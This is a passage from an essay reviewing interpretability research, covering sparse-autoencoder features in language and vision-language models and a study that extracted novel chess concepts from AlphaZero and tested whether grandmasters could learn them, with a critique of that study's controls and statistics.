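This is a good defence of SAEs for studying data, but it doesn't carry over fully to studying models. Peng, Movva and colleagues also count work by Lindsey and others (2025) as a success. After a language model wrote the first line of a rhyming couplet, a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model wrote the second line, which ended in "rabbit". This suggests that the model planned the rhyme. Marking texts that mention rabbits can't test whether it did, so Lindsey and others had to intervene on the model. Explaining a model with a discovered concept still requires evidence that the model uses the concept,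 and getting that evidence involves all the difficulties of interventions.

SHIFT is a middle case because it acts on a model without requiring anyone to specify the unwanted concepts beforehand. Its success suggests that SAE features can be good enough for removing concepts even if they are poor at steering a model toward a chosen one.

Some uses do not involve the internals of the model being studied. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* uses features as tags to compare the writing of different models, and reports that Grok 4 states its assumptions more carefully than other leading models. Readers can check this claim against the texts without knowing how Grok 4 works.

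Critics can reply that the most important problems involve known concepts. For example, a developer who wants a model to forget dangerous biology already knows what to remove. Peng, Movva and colleagues accept that this view may be reasonable, and they have softened their own. The title of the 2025 version, as cited in Peng and colleagues' paper on atomic features, ends with "not to act on known concepts". In the 2026 version, they drop those words and mention increasingly positive results for known concepts.

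In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) looked for SAE features in three vision-language models that were more active on questions about spatial relations than on ordinary questions about images. Removing one of the top features lowered accuracy on questions about the matching relation, such as "above", by 6 to 31 points, while accuracy on general questions changed by at most 1.5 points. They tested each feature on the kind of question that activated it most, so the effect on spatial questions in general is probably smaller. Steering raised spatial accuracy by only 3.6 points over a standard method, and we can't attribute the whole gain to the features because the method also steered at several layers using ordinary difference vectors. Here too, removing a feature had a clearer effect than adding one.

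### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and plays better than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts that strong players don't yet know and tried to teach those concepts to them.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, Schut and colleagues compared the continuation that the search preferred with worse ones it had considered. They then looked for a sparse vector v that minimises ‖v‖₁ subject to

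v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every move t,

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activations along the preferred and the worse continuation. (The inequality needs a margin, because otherwise v = 0 would satisfy it.) The idea is that AlphaZero chose the first continuation because it contains more of some concept. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one considerably stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.

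Most of the resulting vectors might describe a single position or something players already know, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept was teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. As a control, they trained the same network on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

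The second filter tests novelty. The researchers collected activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, and found the main directions in each set. A concept counted as new if the first k directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its vector better than the first k from human games, for every k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 of every 1,000 passed both filters. Because the test compares only games, an idea that grandmasters understand but seldom play could also count as new.

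Four grandmasters, all among the world's best players, took part. Each first attempted puzzles for three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The numbers of correct answers in brackets are inferred from the percentages.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
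|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to its natural square. AlphaZero first placed it where the opponent would want to chase it away with a pawn, then retreated. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king, which later made a queen sacrifice worthwhile. The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying the solutions, and solved two of four new ones afterwards.

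All four players improved, but together they solved only 11 more puzzles, going from 13 of 52 to 24. If all the puzzles were independent and equally hard, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. They probably weren't equally hard, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty may have varied. Each player also saw only three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round, which is too little data to tell which concepts people can learn.

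A more serious problem is that Schut and colleagues describe no control group. The players may have improved because they had practised this kind of puzzle, or because they had learned that AlphaZero often plays unusual moves. In a fair control, grandmasters would study AlphaZero's solutions to random positions before taking the same final test. This control matters because training the student network on random positions also improved its results on concept positions, although by less. The human study is therefore good evidence that grandmasters can learn something from AlphaZero's solutions, but weak evidence that they learned the particular concepts.

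Teaching a concept by example requires the examples to share a real pattern, since otherwise nothing learned from one puzzle would help with the next. The concept doesn't need a name. These concepts never received short names, and the players had to work out for themselves what the positions had in common. Players can also use a concept that AlphaZero doesn't use, as long as the pattern leads to good moves. But the stronger claim that people have learned *AlphaZero's* concept requires that AlphaZero use it. Schut and colleagues tested their method on labelled themes from a standard set of chess puzzles, and amplifying the vector for a theme helped AlphaZero solve more puzzles of that kind. This suggests that the method can find concepts AlphaZero uses, but it doesn't show whether AlphaZero uses the new ones that the grandmasters studied.
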